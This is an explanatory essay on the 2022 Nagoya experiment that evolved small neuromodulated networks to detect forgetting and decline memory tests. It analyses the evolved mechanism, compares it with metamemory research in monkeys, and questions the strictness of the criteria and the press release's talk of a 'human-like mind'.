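To select parents, the program arranges the agents in a row and divides it into groups of five, starting from a different point each time. The best agent in each group becomes the parent of the five agents that replace the group. Selection is gentle because each agent competes only with its neighbours. Even the best genome can fill only five places after one generation, at most ten after two, and at most fifteen after three. Ignoring crossover, it would need at least 60 generations to take over the population, which gives other lineages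 time to improve.

Children differ from their parents in several ways:

- With a probability of 0.1, the program combines the parent's genome with that of a partner from anywhere in the population. It exchanges a block of the two weight tables and mixes the numbers in their learning rules. This is called crossover.
- Each weight, and each of A, B, C and D, has a probability of 0.1 of changing by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.3. For η, which can lie anywhere between −100 and 100, the standard deviation is 3.
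- The program inserts neurons with a probability of 0.04, duplicates them with a probability of 0.02 and deletes them with a probability of 0.06. Additions and deletions therefore roughly balance, and networks have no built-in tendency to grow or shrink.

A run lasts 1,000 generations. In the first 100, the program skips the choice phase, so the agents can earn reward only by remembering. Yamato and colleagues say only that this was meant to guide the early stage of evolution, but it may have been necessary because of how the rewards were set. The first networks have random structures and no memory, so on ordinary trials they would earn at most 0.2 by guessing and 0.3 by declining. If the choice had been available from the start, the population might have settled on declining every test and never evolved a memory. The unsolvable trials begin after generation 100 and make up 50 of the 300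 attempts.

### How the evolved network behaved

The network that Yamato and colleagues analysed was more accurate when it could decline tests than when it could not, and it declined more often as the delay grew. Hampton's monkeys had done the same. These are the results for a delay of 40, with the type 2 d-prime (d′) calculated from the published figures:

| Target | Accuracy on forced tests | Share of tests taken | Accuracy on chosen tests | Accuracy on declined tests, had it taken them | d′ |
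|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00001 | 0.361 | 0.270 | 0.835 | 0.175 | 1.84 |
| 00010 | 0.354 | 0.266 | 0.803 | 0.216 | 1.57 |
| 00100 | 0.340 | 0.240 | 0.764 | 0.205 | 1.47 |
| 01000 | 0.361 | 0.258 | 0.819 | 0.183 | 1.74 |
| 10000 | 0.347 | 0.272 | 0.816 | 0.206 | 1.65 |

After 40 steps the network has usually forgotten the target. It gets only about 35% of forced tests right, where guessing would give 20%. When it can decline, it takes a quarter of the tests and gets about 80% of those right. It would have done no better than chance on the tests it declines.

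Something that varies between trials with the same target and delay must be guiding the network's choice to take or decline a test. Every trial in the table has the same delay, so a network that declined only because a long time had passed would do equally well on the tests it took and the tests it declined. The gap in performance between the two also appears for each target separately, so the network isn't just avoiding a difficult pattern.

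Declining a test seems to do little or no damage to the network's memory. Damage is possible because the network's connections can change during the choice phase, so a decision to decline could lower accuracy on the declined tests. If it did, accuracy over all the tests that follow a choice, taken and declined together, should be lower than accuracy on forced tests. Averaged over the five targets, accuracy is 0.357 after a choice and 0.353 on forced tests.

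For target 00001, the network takes 270 tests in 1,000 trials with a choice and gets about 225 of them right. It declines the other 730, of which it would have got about 128 right. It therefore takes 225 of the 353 tests on which its answer is right, a hit rate of 0.64, and 45 of the 647 on which its answer is wrong, a false-alarm rate of 0.07. These rates give a d′ of 1.84, the highest of the five targets. Combining all five gives 1.65.

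A hit rate of 0.64 means that the network declines more than a third of the tests it would have passed, but it would have passed most of those by luck. It would get about 17.5% of the declined tests for 00001 right, slightly less than the 20% that guessing can achieve. A network that correctly detected that it had forgotten would decline these tests too.

For 00001, the network earns about 0.44 per trial when it can choose whether to take the test, with 0.225 coming from correct answers and 0.219 from declining. It would earn 0.35 by taking every test and 0.3 by declining every test. If it knew in advance which of its answers would be right, it could take only those tests and earn 0.55. Its choices therefore achieve a little under half of the possible gain over taking every test.

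However, such a network would need to predict its own lucky guesses, which it could not do from knowledge of its memory. A fairer standard assumes that the evolved network either remembers the target perfectly or guesses with 17.5% accuracy, the same as on the tests it declined. It would then have to remember the target on about 22% of trials to reach its overall accuracy of 0.353. A perfect judge of memory would take exactly those tests and earn 0.45, barely more than the evolved network does. The network's memory may not be so all-or-nothing, in which case a better judge could earn somewhat more. Even so, the network probably falls short of 0.55 mostly because of luck that it could not have predicted.

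These gains seem too small to have driven the search by themselves. In each generation, an agent meets about six ordinary trials that offer a choice after a delay of 40 or more, and the judgment adds about 0.09 points per trial, or half a point in total. If two-thirds of the unsolvable trials include the choice phase, an agent can earn about 33 points by declining them. Shorter delays must have added something, but the unsolvable trials were probably the main reason declining evolved. The network's ability to detect forgetting after long delays may have begun largely as a by-product of detecting that it had never stored a pattern.

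### One run in ten

Yamato and colleagues ran the search ten times. Only one run produced a network that met their strictest criterion for metamemory, which requires the network to act on an internal representation of the state of its memory. All the figures above describe that network. The paper does not report the results of the other nine runs, so some may have produced networks that met a looser criterion, or that declined sensibly for some other reason.

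Ten runs are also too few to estimate how often the search succeeds. Only one succeeded, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3% to 45%. The rate applies only to a version of the task that the group had changed, after studying earlier networks, to make success more likely. Nagoya University emphasises in its press release that the network evolved without relying on human hands. That is true of the wiring and the learning rule, but people chose the probe that makes a stored memory readable, the large reward for declining unsolvable trials and the 100 generations of memory training.

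Yamato and colleagues argue that evolving a mechanism in a computer tests its "evolutionary plausibility", which experiments on animals cannot do. If two mechanisms could explain a monkey's behaviour, it would help to know which evolves more readily. One success in ten runs shows that selection on this task can produce a network of the strictest kind, but not that it usually does. The group's earlier experiments also show that simpler mechanisms can pass the same behavioural test.

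### Work after 2022

Nagoya University's list of Arita's publications, as of March 2024, includes two later papers that take the idea in different directions. A 2023 paper by Yamato, Suzuki and Arita covers the design and first results of a "joint metamemory experiment" intended to evolve co-representation, a term psychologists use for keeping a partner's task in mind alongside one's own. A January 2024 paper by Takai, Suzuki and Arita is about the evolution of metacognitive behaviour in recurrent networks with modulatory neurons.

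A year earlier, the same three researchers had used a search for food instead of a choice between patterns. In *Evolution of metamemory with a neuromodulated neural network in a foraging task* (Takai, Suzuki and Arita, 2023), an agent learns at the start where the food is and then has to move towards it from memory. If it has forgotten the location, it does better by staying away than by setting out and failing. The researchers evolved the agent's network by combining modulatory neurons with NEAT, a widely used method that evolves a network's structure along with its weights.

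The evolved agents tended to avoid more distant food. This fits metamemory, because a longer journey leaves more time to forget, but it is weaker evidence than the 2022 results at a fixed delay. The agent learns the food's location at the start, so it could avoid distant food based on distance alone, before forgetting anything. Takai and colleagues also found that the network's avoidance drew on part of the structure that uses the location to make foraging decisions. They concluded only that this process might be equivalent to metamemory.

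## How does the evolved network detect that it has forgotten?

The network that Yamato and colleagues analysed stores the target pattern in five connections to the core modulatory neuron, one from each of the neurons that receive the pattern's digits. During the choice phase, the core neuron sums its input from these connections and from the signal that marks the phase. If the total is negative, the network declines the test.

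The researchers worked this out from how the neurons' outputs and the connection weights changed over time. They do not report the more direct test of erasing or altering a stored memory to see whether the network's choice changed.

### Writing the pattern and protecting it

The five connections can change only while the core modulatory neuron receives a modulatory signal. It receives signals from two other modulatory neurons. In the study phase, these signals do not cancel out, so the five connections change. Each connection becomes positive if its digit is 1 and negative if its digit is 0. After 00001, for example, the fifth connection is positive and the first four are negative.

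The simplest form of Hebb's rule could not record the zeros, because it multiplies the two neurons' outputs and an input of 0 makes the product zero. The constant term D in the extended rule solves this problem because, as Soltoggio and colleagues point out, it lets a connection change even when the neurons at its ends are inactive.

Suppose, for illustration, that the learning rate is 20, B is 1, D is −0.5, and A and C are zero. The evolved values may be quite different. With the gate fully open, an input of 1 changes its weight by 20 × (1 − 0.5) = +10 per step, and an input of 0 changes its weight by 20 × (−0.5) = −10. The model keeps weights between −10 and 10, and the network receives the target for three steps, so each weight has time to reach one of the limits, wherever it started.

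During the delay, the two gate signals cancel out, so the weights do not change. In Soltoggio and colleagues' model, modulation affects only connections from ordinary neurons. If the Nagoya network works the same way, the connections that carry the gate signals stay fixed during a trial, so the network cannot accidentally alter the mechanism that protects its weights.

### How the memory decays

The protection lasts only as long as the two signals balance. Suppose they are +5 and −5, and noise weakens the second to −4.7. The total modulatory signal, m, is then 0.3, and tanh(m) is about 0.29, so the connections learn at about 29% of full speed. With the invented learning rule above, an input of 0 lowers its weight by about 2.9 per step. A weight of 10 would turn negative after four steps, and a long delay can last more than a hundred steps.

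Yamato and colleagues report that the stored weights tend to fall towards −10, but do not say why. A likely reason is that the network receives 00000 throughout the delay. If the learning rule records a 0 as a negative weight, then whenever noise reopens the gate, the network starts to overwrite the target with those zeros. The memory would then gradually turn into a blank pattern rather than simply fade.

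Noise could also raise the weights under the same rule, if it made the total modulatory signal −0.3 instead of 0.3. Since the weights mostly fall, the imbalance presumably tends to have the same sign as the signal that wrote the pattern. Four of the five weights are already negative, so the downward drift mainly threatens the connection that records the 1.

### Probing the memory

In the choice phase, the five pattern inputs each receive 0.25 and the choice input receives 1. Suppose that the target was 00001 and that the network has kept it perfectly, with a weight of 10 on the fifth connection and −10 on the other four. Suppose also that the choice signal reaches the core modulatory neuron through a weight of 10. These are idealised weights, not the ones Yamato and colleagues measured. The neuron's total input is:

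0.25 × 10 + 4 × 0.25 × (−10) + 1 × 10 = +2.5

If the network has forgotten the pattern completely, all five weights are −10 and the total is:

5 × 0.25 × (−10) + 1 × 10 = −2.5

The core modulatory neuron outputs the tanh of this total, which is about 0.99 when the network remembers and −0.99 when it has forgotten.

The choice signal makes the sign of the total informative. In this example, it contributes 10, which exactly offsets the four negative connections and leaves 0.25 times the weight that records the 1. When that weight falls below zero, so does the total. The network stores the pattern in the signs of its connections, so the pattern disappears at the same moment.

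The core modulatory neuron cannot excite the declining neuron directly, because modulatory neurons only affect learning. The network instead makes its decision by changing its own connections in a very brief period of learning. When the memory is missing, the core neuron's negative output reaches the declining neuron as a positive modulatory signal, presumably through a connection with a negative weight. The weights of connections from other neurons to the declining neuron then rise, its output becomes positive, and the network declines. When the memory is present, the modulatory signal has the opposite sign, so these weights should fall.

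Each input also has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, which a weight of 10 increases to 1. Together, the six inputs give the total a standard deviation of about 2.45. Either total is 2.5 away from zero, so a single reading would have the wrong sign about 15% of the time. The choice phase lasts four steps, so the network may get several readings with fresh noise, which would make its decision more reliable.

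The mechanism also depends on the size of the probe. With a probe of 0.1, and a choice weight reduced to 4 to match, the totals would be only +1 and −1, and noise would make about a third of single readings wrong. With a probe above one-third, even a choice weight of 10 could not offset the four negative connections, so a perfect memory would give a negative total. With these idealised weights, 0.25 is the largest probe that allows a cut-off exactly halfway between remembering and forgetting. Yamato and colleagues do not explain why they chose 0.25. A network with less extreme weights could work with other values, but using 0.25 may have made this mechanism easier to evolve.

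### A wrong memory can pass

The total depends on how many of the five connections are positive, and not on which ones they are. The idealised weights therefore imply that the probe detects whether the network has stored some pattern, but not whether it is the right one. The table shows what would happen after the target 00001:

| State of the memory | Signs of the five connections | Total | Choice |
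|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | − − − − + | +2.5 | takes the test |
| Erased | − − − − − | −2.5 | declines |
| Changed into 01000 | − + − − − | +2.5 | takes the test |
| Mixed with 01000 | − + − − + | +7.5 | takes the test |

A memory that has changed into another pattern passes the network's check as easily as an intact one. A mixture of two patterns gives an even higher total, although the network could no longer tell which of the two it had seen. The network could detect these errors only if it had something to compare the memory with, such as a second copy stored elsewhere.

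It is unclear how often this happens. The downward drift should make erased memories more common than altered ones. At a delay of 40, the network failed about a fifth of the tests it took. Altered memories could explain some of these errors, but so could noisy readings and memories that decayed between the choice and the test. Yamato and colleagues do not separate these causes.

They do report that the core modulatory neuron's reading of the memory also helps the network pick out the target in the test phase. Takai and colleagues found a similar overlap in their foraging network. The idealised weights show how one neuron could do both jobs. In the test phase, the choice signal is 0, so the core modulatory neuron receives +10 when the target appears and −10 when any other pattern does.

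However, this cannot be the whole explanation. A network that had forgotten the target would receive −10 for every pattern. If it responded only to positive totals, it would choose nothing and score zero. Yet the evolved network would have done about as well as guessing if it had taken the tests it declined. Something the idealised weights leave out must make it respond even when it has forgotten.

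The same weights may explain why the unsolvable trials might have been so useful to the search. A study phase without a target should make all five connections negative, and they are also all negative when a target has been completely forgotten. The core modulatory neuron therefore cannot distinguish a forgotten pattern from one the network never received, so rewarding the network for declining unsolvable trials would also have favoured declining after forgetting.

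### The two mechanisms from 2019

The group's earlier networks passed the behavioural test without reading the stored pattern. Some avoided targets that were hard to remember, which worked because they forgot those targets more often.

Other networks declined after a disturbance. This was usually a good decision, because a disturbance strong enough to change the network was also likely to damage the memory. However, Yamato and colleagues call the resulting link between the memory and the circuit for declining spurious. They compare the disturbance detector to the "memory flag" hypothesis, in which an animal uses an indicator that a memory is present without being aware of the memory's contents.

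The 2022 network also detects only the presence of a pattern, so the comparison with a flag partly fits it too, but it reads the same connections that hold the pattern. In a simulation, researchers could distinguish the three mechanisms by changing the memory and the disturbance independently. If they erased the stored pattern and left the rest of the network alone, the 2022 network should decline the test, while a network that relies on signs of disturbance might take it. If they disturbed the network and then restored the pattern, the 2022 network should take the test and the disturbance detector should decline it. A network that avoids difficult targets should behave the same way in both cases, because its choice depends only on the target.

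### A simpler circuit that would behave alike

A network can also read the stored pattern without a modulatory neuron. Yamato and colleagues sketch an alternative network in which the declining neuron has negative connections to the answering neurons. When the network detects no memory, the declining neuron activates and suppresses the answers. The result of the check affects behaviour directly, without first changing the connections that control declining.

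The idealised weights show that such a circuit could be simple. Suppose the five stored connections lead to an ordinary neuron instead of the core modulatory neuron. Its total input would still be +2.5 when the network remembers and −2.5 when it has forgotten. If this neuron connects to the declining neuron with a weight of −2, forgetting gives the declining neuron an input of about 2 and an output of about 0.96, well above the 1/3 needed to decline. Remembering gives an output of about −0.96, so the network takes the test. Modulatory neurons would still have to write and protect the pattern, but would not have to act on other modulatory neurons.

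Yamato and colleagues do not report building or evolving their simpler alternative circuit, so its matching behaviour is a prediction from its structure. The evolved network's check leaves a trace in its connections that can outlast the activity that produced it, whereas the result of the simpler circuit's check exists only as activity and disappears when the probe ends unless something else stores it. The researchers think this difference matters to whether a network has metamemory in the strictest sense.

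### Why the group expected second-order modulation to matter

Second-order learning is learning that changes how a system learns. *Hierarchical Learning for Maze Navigation* (2025) traces the idea to the psychologist Harry Harlow, who studied "learning to learn" in 1949. In *Selection for Representation in Higher-Order Adaptation* (2015), Arnold, Suzuki and Arita argued that selection for second-order learning favours networks that form internal representations of their surroundings.

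Arnold and colleagues argue that selection for learning indirectly favours an internal structure that matches the world. Selection acts on what an animal or a network does, but internal organisation affects how easily learning can change that behaviour. If a network has a part that corresponds to some feature of the world, it can respond to a change in that feature by adjusting that part. A network without such a part may need many adjustments at once. By extension, they argue, selection for second-order learning should favour ways of learning that build such a match during a lifetime.

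The main example is a maze with three paths to food, in which the two shorter paths join before they reach the food. A rat explores the maze when it isn't hungry. Later, when hungry, it finds the shortest path blocked. If the block is before the junction, the rat should take the second path. If the block is after the junction, only the longest path leads to the food. A rat that chooses correctly without trying the other paths has changed its behaviour after a single observation, and the right change depends on the layout of that maze. Exploring the maze must therefore have changed what the rat learns from seeing a block, which makes this second-order learning.

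Arnold and colleagues evolved networks that could solve mazes of this kind, and every solution they observed used at least second-order plasticity. They acknowledge that this does not prove that simpler networks can't solve them. They also built the networks partly from ready-made grids of neurons inspired by the rat hippocampus, which made it easier for memory structures to emerge.

A second experiment, without such ready-made parts, is better evidence because it included a comparison. Networks had to predict the actions of a partner whose behaviour depended on a hidden string of binary digits. When the digits changed often, one at a time, the evolved networks represented individual digits in small sets of connections, and the researchers could read and alter the information a network held about its partner. When the string stayed the same, the networks still learned to predict the partner,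 but no such representation was evident.

The 2022 circuit has the structure this theory describes. The connections to the declining neuron help determine what the network does. The core modulatory neuron changes those connections, which is first-order learning. The two gate neurons change the connections to the core modulatory neuron. This is second-order learning, because it alters how the core modulatory neuron will change the connections to the declining neuron. The target pattern is therefore stored in a part of the network that controls learning.

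It is less clear that the memory test selects for this structure. Arnold and colleagues expected the maze to require second-order plasticity, but the simpler circuit suggests that a network can decline the test sensibly without it. Yamato and colleagues conclude that second-order plasticity is important for metamemory in the strict sense. But they also argue that a network with only first-order plasticity would not meet their strictest criterion, so it is not surprising that the one network that met it had second-order plasticity.

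Comparing searches with and without second-order modulation, in which modulatory neurons act on one another, would be more informative. Soltoggio and colleagues made a similar comparison for modulatory neurons in general. They ran 50 searches with fixed connections, 50 with connections that learned all the time, and 50 in which modulatory neurons could control learning. Modulatory neurons gave only a small advantage over constant learning in a maze with one turning point, but a considerable one in a maze with two, where the network had more to remember. Yamato and colleagues report no runs without second-order modulation. Such runs could show whether second-order modulation makes it easier to evolve a network that declines the test when it has forgotten, or whether the search would find a simpler circuit just as often.

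## Does the network monitor its memory, or follow a simpler rule?

The simpler circuit would decline the same tests as the evolved network, so their choices alone cannot show that only one has metamemory in the strict sense. Yamato and colleagues therefore classify networks by mechanism, using three increasingly strict criteria, and conclude that the evolved network meets all three. The evidence for the first two is good. The network meets the third only if a change in its wiring counts as a representation of its memory.

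### Three criteria

A network meets the first criterion if it passes a behavioural test of metamemory without relying mainly on particular stimuli. A network that declines the memory test whenever it sees the stimulus 10000 does not meet this criterion. The evolved network does, because it mostly declines the tests it would fail, even when the target and the delay are the same.

To meet the second criterion, the network must also read some part of what it has stored about the stimulus. The evolved network does this when its core modulatory neuron reads the five connections that hold the pattern. This probably detects only that a pattern is present, which is very little of the stored content, but the criterion requires only some part of it.

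The third criterion requires the judgment to rest mainly on a second-order representation that the network has built. The five connections are a first-order representation because they represent the target. Yamato and colleagues also require the network to store information about the state of that memory. In their view, the connections to the declining neuron do this. The core modulatory neuron changes these connections according to its reading, and they take the changed connections to represent whether the network remembers.

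Their verdicts on four mechanisms are as follows:

| Mechanism | Not driven by particular stimuli | Reads stored content | Uses a second-order representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids patterns that are hard to remember | no | no | no |
| Detects a disturbance in the network | yes | no | no |
| Simpler circuit (proposed, not built) | yes | yes | no |
| Evolved network of 2022 | yes | yes | yes |

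### The dispute over monkeys

The criteria address objections that researchers had raised to animal experiments. The critics mostly accept that rhesus monkeys pass the tests, but dispute what the monkeys are doing when they pass. One of Hampton's two monkeys met his criteria in every condition, and the other met them in all but one.

Hampton distinguishes between public and private mechanisms. If someone asked whether you remember the title of B. F. Skinner's first book, you would try to recall it. This judgment is private because nobody else could check your memory for you. But if a friend asks whether you could answer a six-year-old's question about psychology, you can judge from your expertise and from what six-year-olds tend to ask. Your friend could judge this about as well as you could, which makes the judgment public.

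Since animals cannot describe what they consult, Hampton infers a private mechanism only after excluding the public ones. He considers three kinds:

- The animal may respond to features of the test or its surroundings that go with difficulty, such as a long delay.
- It may respond to its own observable behaviour, such as hesitation.
- The responses may compete, so that an animal with no strong urge to answer declines simply because nothing else comes first.

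This left introspection as the most likely explanation for his 2001 experiment, but his conclusion was tentative because there could be explanations he had not considered.

The network also does well on this test. It must choose whether to decline before it sees the test patterns, so declining doesn't compete with possible answers. It has no posture to use as a cue, and the comparison at a fixed delay rules out the target and the delay as cues. The information it uses is private in the sense that nobody could get it from the inputs alone, although an experimenter can read every weight.

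The comparative psychologist Josep Call raised one of the public explanations: an animal might decline the test when an item looks difficult. Some of the Nagoya group's 2019 networks did this. The explanation is less convincing for Hampton's monkeys, because they saw new pictures every day and declined when they had been shown no picture.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers made a more fundamental objection. He accepts that the cue may be internal, but argues that metacognition is cognition about cognition and so requires a second-order representation. A monkey might have only a weak belief that it saw a picture of a bird, which would produce only a weak urge to take the test, so the monkey would choose the guaranteed food. The belief is about the bird, and nothing in the monkey needs to represent the belief as weak. A long delay would weaken the belief further, and leaving out the picture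 would prevent it from forming, so this first-order explanation also predicts what Hampton found in those two conditions.

Other critics appeal to associative learning. In 2012, Mike Le Pelley showed that a simple reinforcement-learning model could reproduce the way monkeys avoid the hardest trials in a perceptual test. Such a model learns how much reward to expect from each response to each stimulus. If answering after a certain tone earns food half the time, and declining is worth 0.7 times as much as that food, the model will learn to decline after that tone even though it has no sense of uncertainty.

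This works when the stimulus itself signals difficulty, as the tone did for the dolphin. In a memory test with new pictures every day and a fixed delay, no visible stimulus signals difficulty, so the model would need an internal cue, such as the strength of a memory. But a monkey that had learned to decline the test when its memory was weak would be using information about its memory. Hampton notes that a response may become linked to an internal state by the same rules that link it to a light. Associative learning can therefore explain how an animal came to use a cue, but it doesn't settle whether the cue is private.

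In a commentary on models of this kind, Hampton also argued that if simple associative and competitive processes were sufficient, distantly related species that share them should all pass, yet pigeons and New World monkeys pass less readily than humans and Old World monkeys. Hampton, Engelberg and Brady (2020), in *Explicit memory and cognition in monkeys*, report that capuchins, which are New World monkeys, do worse than rhesus monkeys even with identical procedures. The evidence is also weak for dogs, and fairly strong but limited for rats. They think it is too early to say whether the species really differ or whether researchers have used different techniques and put in different amounts of effort. Hampton (2019) also reports that monkeys' metacognition gets worse when they have a competing mental task, which suggests that judging memory takes mental effort and is not a purely automatic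 habit.

### Seven explanations of one behaviour

*Evaluation of seven hypotheses for metamemory performance in rhesus monkeys* (Basile, Schroeder and colleagues, 2014) is the most systematic reply to the critics. The researchers adapted the food-tube experiments to a computer. Before each memory test, a monkey could take the test or see the answer again first. If monkeys monitor their memory, they should ask to see the answer more often when their memory is poor.

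They did, both when memory varied naturally and when the experimenters weakened it. The researchers found no support for six other explanations:

- The monkey responds to its own behaviour, such as hesitation.
- It has learned by rote which response to make in which situation.
- It looks because something it expected did not happen.
- It looks only when no urge to answer gets in the way.
- It follows a general habit of searching until it finds what it wants.
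- It keeps its body pointed towards the answer, and looks when its posture gives it no guidance.

The seventh, memory monitoring, received support repeatedly. There was also limited evidence that monkeys monitor how easily a memory comes to mind.

This is good evidence against explanations like Call's and against response competition, though a replication by sceptics would strengthen it, since it comes from Hampton's own laboratory. It is much weaker evidence against Carruthers's view. If the strength of a memory guides the choice, a first-order theorist can say that the strength affects the choice directly, without being represented. In the Nagoya group's terms, Basile and colleagues' results support something like the second criterion but don't settle whether the third is met.

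The same is true of most of this literature. *Knowing Ourselves Together*, a paper on the cultural origins of metacognition, notes that it is difficult to tell from behaviour alone whether an animal's metacognition is explicit or produced by first-order computations.

### People also rely on cues

People may not always meet the strictest criterion. Yamato and colleagues, summarizing work by the psychologist Asher Koriat, write that people cannot directly measure the strength of a memory and instead infer it from cues such as familiarity and ease of processing. A student who has read a chapter three times finds it easy to read, and may take this as a sign that she will remember it in the exam. She often will, but the chapter may be easy to read only because the book is open in front of her.

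Monkeys seem to make similar mistakes. Ferrigno et al. (2019) found that monkeys' confidence, like people's, depends partly on conspicuous features of the stimuli and on faulty rules of thumb.

Yamato and colleagues conclude that human metamemory certainly meets the second criterion, and leave open whether it meets the third. The first conclusion seems too confident. If the student judges her memory of a page only by how easy it was to read, she isn't using what she stored about it. Her judgment then resembles that of the 2019 disturbance detector more than that of the 2022 evolved network, because she and the detector both rely on a sign that usually accompanies good or bad memory. Judgments made after trying to recall something probably do draw on stored content, so human metamemory may meet the second criterion only some of the time.

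One neuron in the evolved network reads the stored weights themselves, so the network has more direct access to its memory than people have in Koriat's account. This makes its judgment a more convincing case of self-monitoring, but a poorer model of how people judge what they remember.

It also suggests that the third criterion, which leaves human cases in doubt, is too strict for metamemory in general. That criterion is useful for Carruthers's question about second-order representation, but the second criterion seems strict enough for asking whether a system can judge its memory and act on the judgment. Indirect cues should also count to some degree if they work across many situations.

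### Where is the second-order representation?

Yamato and colleagues argue that the evolved network meets the third criterion because it stores the result of its check in its connections, whereas the simpler circuit uses the result immediately and stores nothing.

However, they identify two different things as the network's model of its memory. When they apply the third criterion, the model is the changed connections to the declining neuron, but when they compare the network with Nelson and Narens's two levels, it is the state of the core modulatory neuron, which corresponds to the meta level's model of the object level. The second answer undermines the contrast with the simpler circuit, which also needs a neuron whose activity shows whether the memory is present. It is hard to see why such activity would be a model of the memory in one network but not in the other.

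The difference must then be that the network stores the result. Storage would be useful if the network needed the result later, but the 2022 task never requires this. The network makes its choice within the four steps of the choice phase. If it declines, the trial ends, and the program resets the network before the next attempt. In this task, storing the result only makes the path from the reading to the choice slightly longer.

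One could reply that a state represents whatever it carries information about, provided the system uses the state because it carries that information. The changed connections carry information about the memory, and selection favoured them at least partly because declining on that basis earned reward, so by this standard they are a second-order representation. But the activity in the simpler circuit would also qualify, and so might the strength of a monkey's belief if evolution or learning had made use of it. Anyone who counts the evolved network but not the simpler circuit has to explain why storage in connections matters, and Yamato and colleagues offer little explanation.

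Based on the comparison with Nelson and Narens's two-level model, the researchers also suggest that networks with a similar structure could evolve to make other metamemory judgments, such as judgments of learning and confidence ratings after an answer, but they have not tested this. In the decline task, the network cannot study longer, search again or repair its memory, so it shows little of the control over remembering that the model describes.

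### Disabling the judgment while sparing the memory

Researchers studying monkeys have gone further than the Nagoya study by interfering with the mechanism as well as observing it. Smithsonian Magazine's *A Wise Monkey Knows How Little He Knows* describes a study by the physiologist Kentaro Miyamoto and colleagues. They showed two macaques a series of pictures, then another picture, and asked whether it had been in the series. The monkey answered yes or no with a joystick and then bet on its answer. A high bet earned a lot of juice if the answer was right, but no juice and an extra wait if it was wrong. A low bet always earned a little juice.

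The researchers scanned the monkeys' brains during the task and found two areas whose activity differed between high and low bets. When they temporarily inactivated these areas with an injected drug, the monkeys recognised pictures about as well as before, but their bets matched their accuracy much less closely. According to Juntendo University's *You know what you know?* (2017), each series contained four pictures, and one area dealt with memory for the first picture and the other with memory for the last. The researchers concluded that these areas supervise recognition without contributing to it.

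Other studies point to the same part of the brain. Kwok, Cai and Buckley (2019), in *Mnemonic Introspection in Macaques Is Dependent on Superior Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex*, found that judgments about memory depended on that area but not on the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies above the eyes. They also describe a second inactivation study, which found that an area further forward was involved in awareness of ignorance. In *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance*, four monkeys showed their confidence by wagering time, and magnetic stimulation of a prefrontal area affected their metacognition independently of their task performance.

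These results are hard to reconcile with the simplest first-order explanation, in which a weak memory leads directly to a low bet. If that were right, anything that spared the memory should also spare the bet. There must be a process between the two that can fail separately. *Knowing Ourselves Together* accepts that such findings suggest some form of second-order computation, but adds that the computation may be automatic and that animals may acquire it through simple reinforcement learning.

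It is less clear what information the process uses. Miyamoto's monkeys bet after answering, so they could have used the speed of their answers as a cue. If the inactivated area links slow answers to low bets, inactivating it would produce the same result. Bets also may not measure what people mean by confidence. *Linking Metacognition and Mindreading* found no correlation between people's results on a betting task of this type and on a task that asked for explicit confidence judgments. An earlier study found the same for a task with an option to decline. But the tasks differ in other ways, and noisy measures can hide a real correlation, so these results are a reason for caution rather than proof that bets don't measure confidence.

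### What the same experiment would show in the network

In the circuit that Yamato and colleagues describe, the network needs the core modulatory neuron to remember the target as well as to judge its memory. Removing that neuron should therefore eliminate the network's judgment and much of its memory, so it should not reproduce the result in monkeys.

A more selective cut should separate memory from judgment. If an experimenter removed only the core neuron's influence on the declining neuron, the network should still do as well as before on forced tests, but its choices about whether to decline would no longer depend on its memory. Its type 2 d-prime should therefore fall to about zero. However, the corresponding cut in the simpler circuit should have the same effect, so this result would show that memory and judgment are separable, but not that the judgment involves a second-order representation.

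To tell the circuits apart, an experimenter could stop the connections to the declining neuron from changing during the choice phase. The evolved network should then be unable to decline appropriately, while the simpler circuit should be unaffected. The experimenter could also set these connections to the values they normally take after forgetting, while leaving the memory intact. The evolved network should then decline a test it could have passed, which would be good evidence that the changed connections cause the decision. But forcing the simpler circuit's reading neuron into its "forgotten" state would cause the same mistake, so a causal role is not sufficient either.

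A better test would require the network to store its judgment. The probe could end some time before the choice, so that the network had to keep the result until then. Or the network could make two later choices, whether to decline the test and whether to see the target again, as Basile and colleagues' monkeys did. If altering one stored result changed both choices appropriately, it would be much more natural to call that result a representation of the network's memory. For now, the claim that the network meets the third criterion seems a reasonable interpretation of its wiring, not something the experiment established.

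### What one success in ten can say about animals

Yamato and colleagues want to apply their argument from evolutionary plausibility to the dispute over metamemory in animals, where researchers often cannot tell from behaviour alone which of two proposed mechanisms is at work.

A single success is enough to show that selection can produce a network that reads its own memory. But choosing between explanations requires knowing how often each kind of network evolves. Suppose four of the nine other runs produced networks that passed the behavioural test by simpler means. Then only one in five of the networks that behaved like Hampton's monkeys would have met the strictest criterion, and the experiment would favour the simpler explanations. If none of the nine passed the behavioural test, it would favour the strict explanation. Yamato and colleagues do not report which case is closer to what happened.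 The group's earlier searches produced simpler mechanisms, which suggests that these are easier to find, although the method has changed since.

The frequencies would also depend on the researchers' settings, such as the probe, the reward for declining and the unsolvable trials. Researchers could use the frequencies to argue about animals only if they had reason to think the settings resemble the conditions in which monkeys evolved, or if the results stayed the same across many settings.

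Another mismatch is that each run of the search used 90 million attempts at this very task, while the ancestors of Hampton's monkeys were not selected for declining tests. The monkeys learned the task within their own lives, using abilities that had presumably evolved for something else. Hampton and colleagues still list the ecological or social demands behind those abilities as an open question. A closer match to the animal case would be to evolve networks on other tasks that reward judging one's memory, and only then introduce the option to decline.

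For these reasons, the group goes too far in concluding that its results support a link between passing Hampton's test and having metamemory. Its own 2019 networks passed without reading their memories. The 2022 network shows that a network that passes can have metamemory, and Basile and colleagues' experiments are much better evidence that rhesus monkeys that pass do have it.

### A human-like mind?

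In *Creating artificial intelligence that acts more human by knowing that it knows*, Nagoya University's press release for the 2022 study, the researchers hope their work will provide clues to creating artificial intelligence with a "human-like mind" and even consciousness. The paper ends with a similar hope about artificial consciousness. Neither document claims that the network is conscious, but a reader of the press release could easily think the experiment measured something close to consciousness.

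The experiment measured whether a very small network declines a test more often when it would fail. It did not measure subjective experience, and the network's self-knowledge was limited to whether it had a pattern stored.

Research on people and animals links memory monitoring to consciousness. People are usually aware of the memories they can monitor, and *Towards a comparative science of emotion* lists metacognition among the functions that researchers often treat as markers of consciousness in animals, though it notes that the association remains controversial. Hampton and colleagues set aside the question of experience and ask what an animal can do only if it has access to its memory. They warn against inferring awareness from complex behaviour, since people can learn skills and use grammar correctly without being aware of what they have learned.

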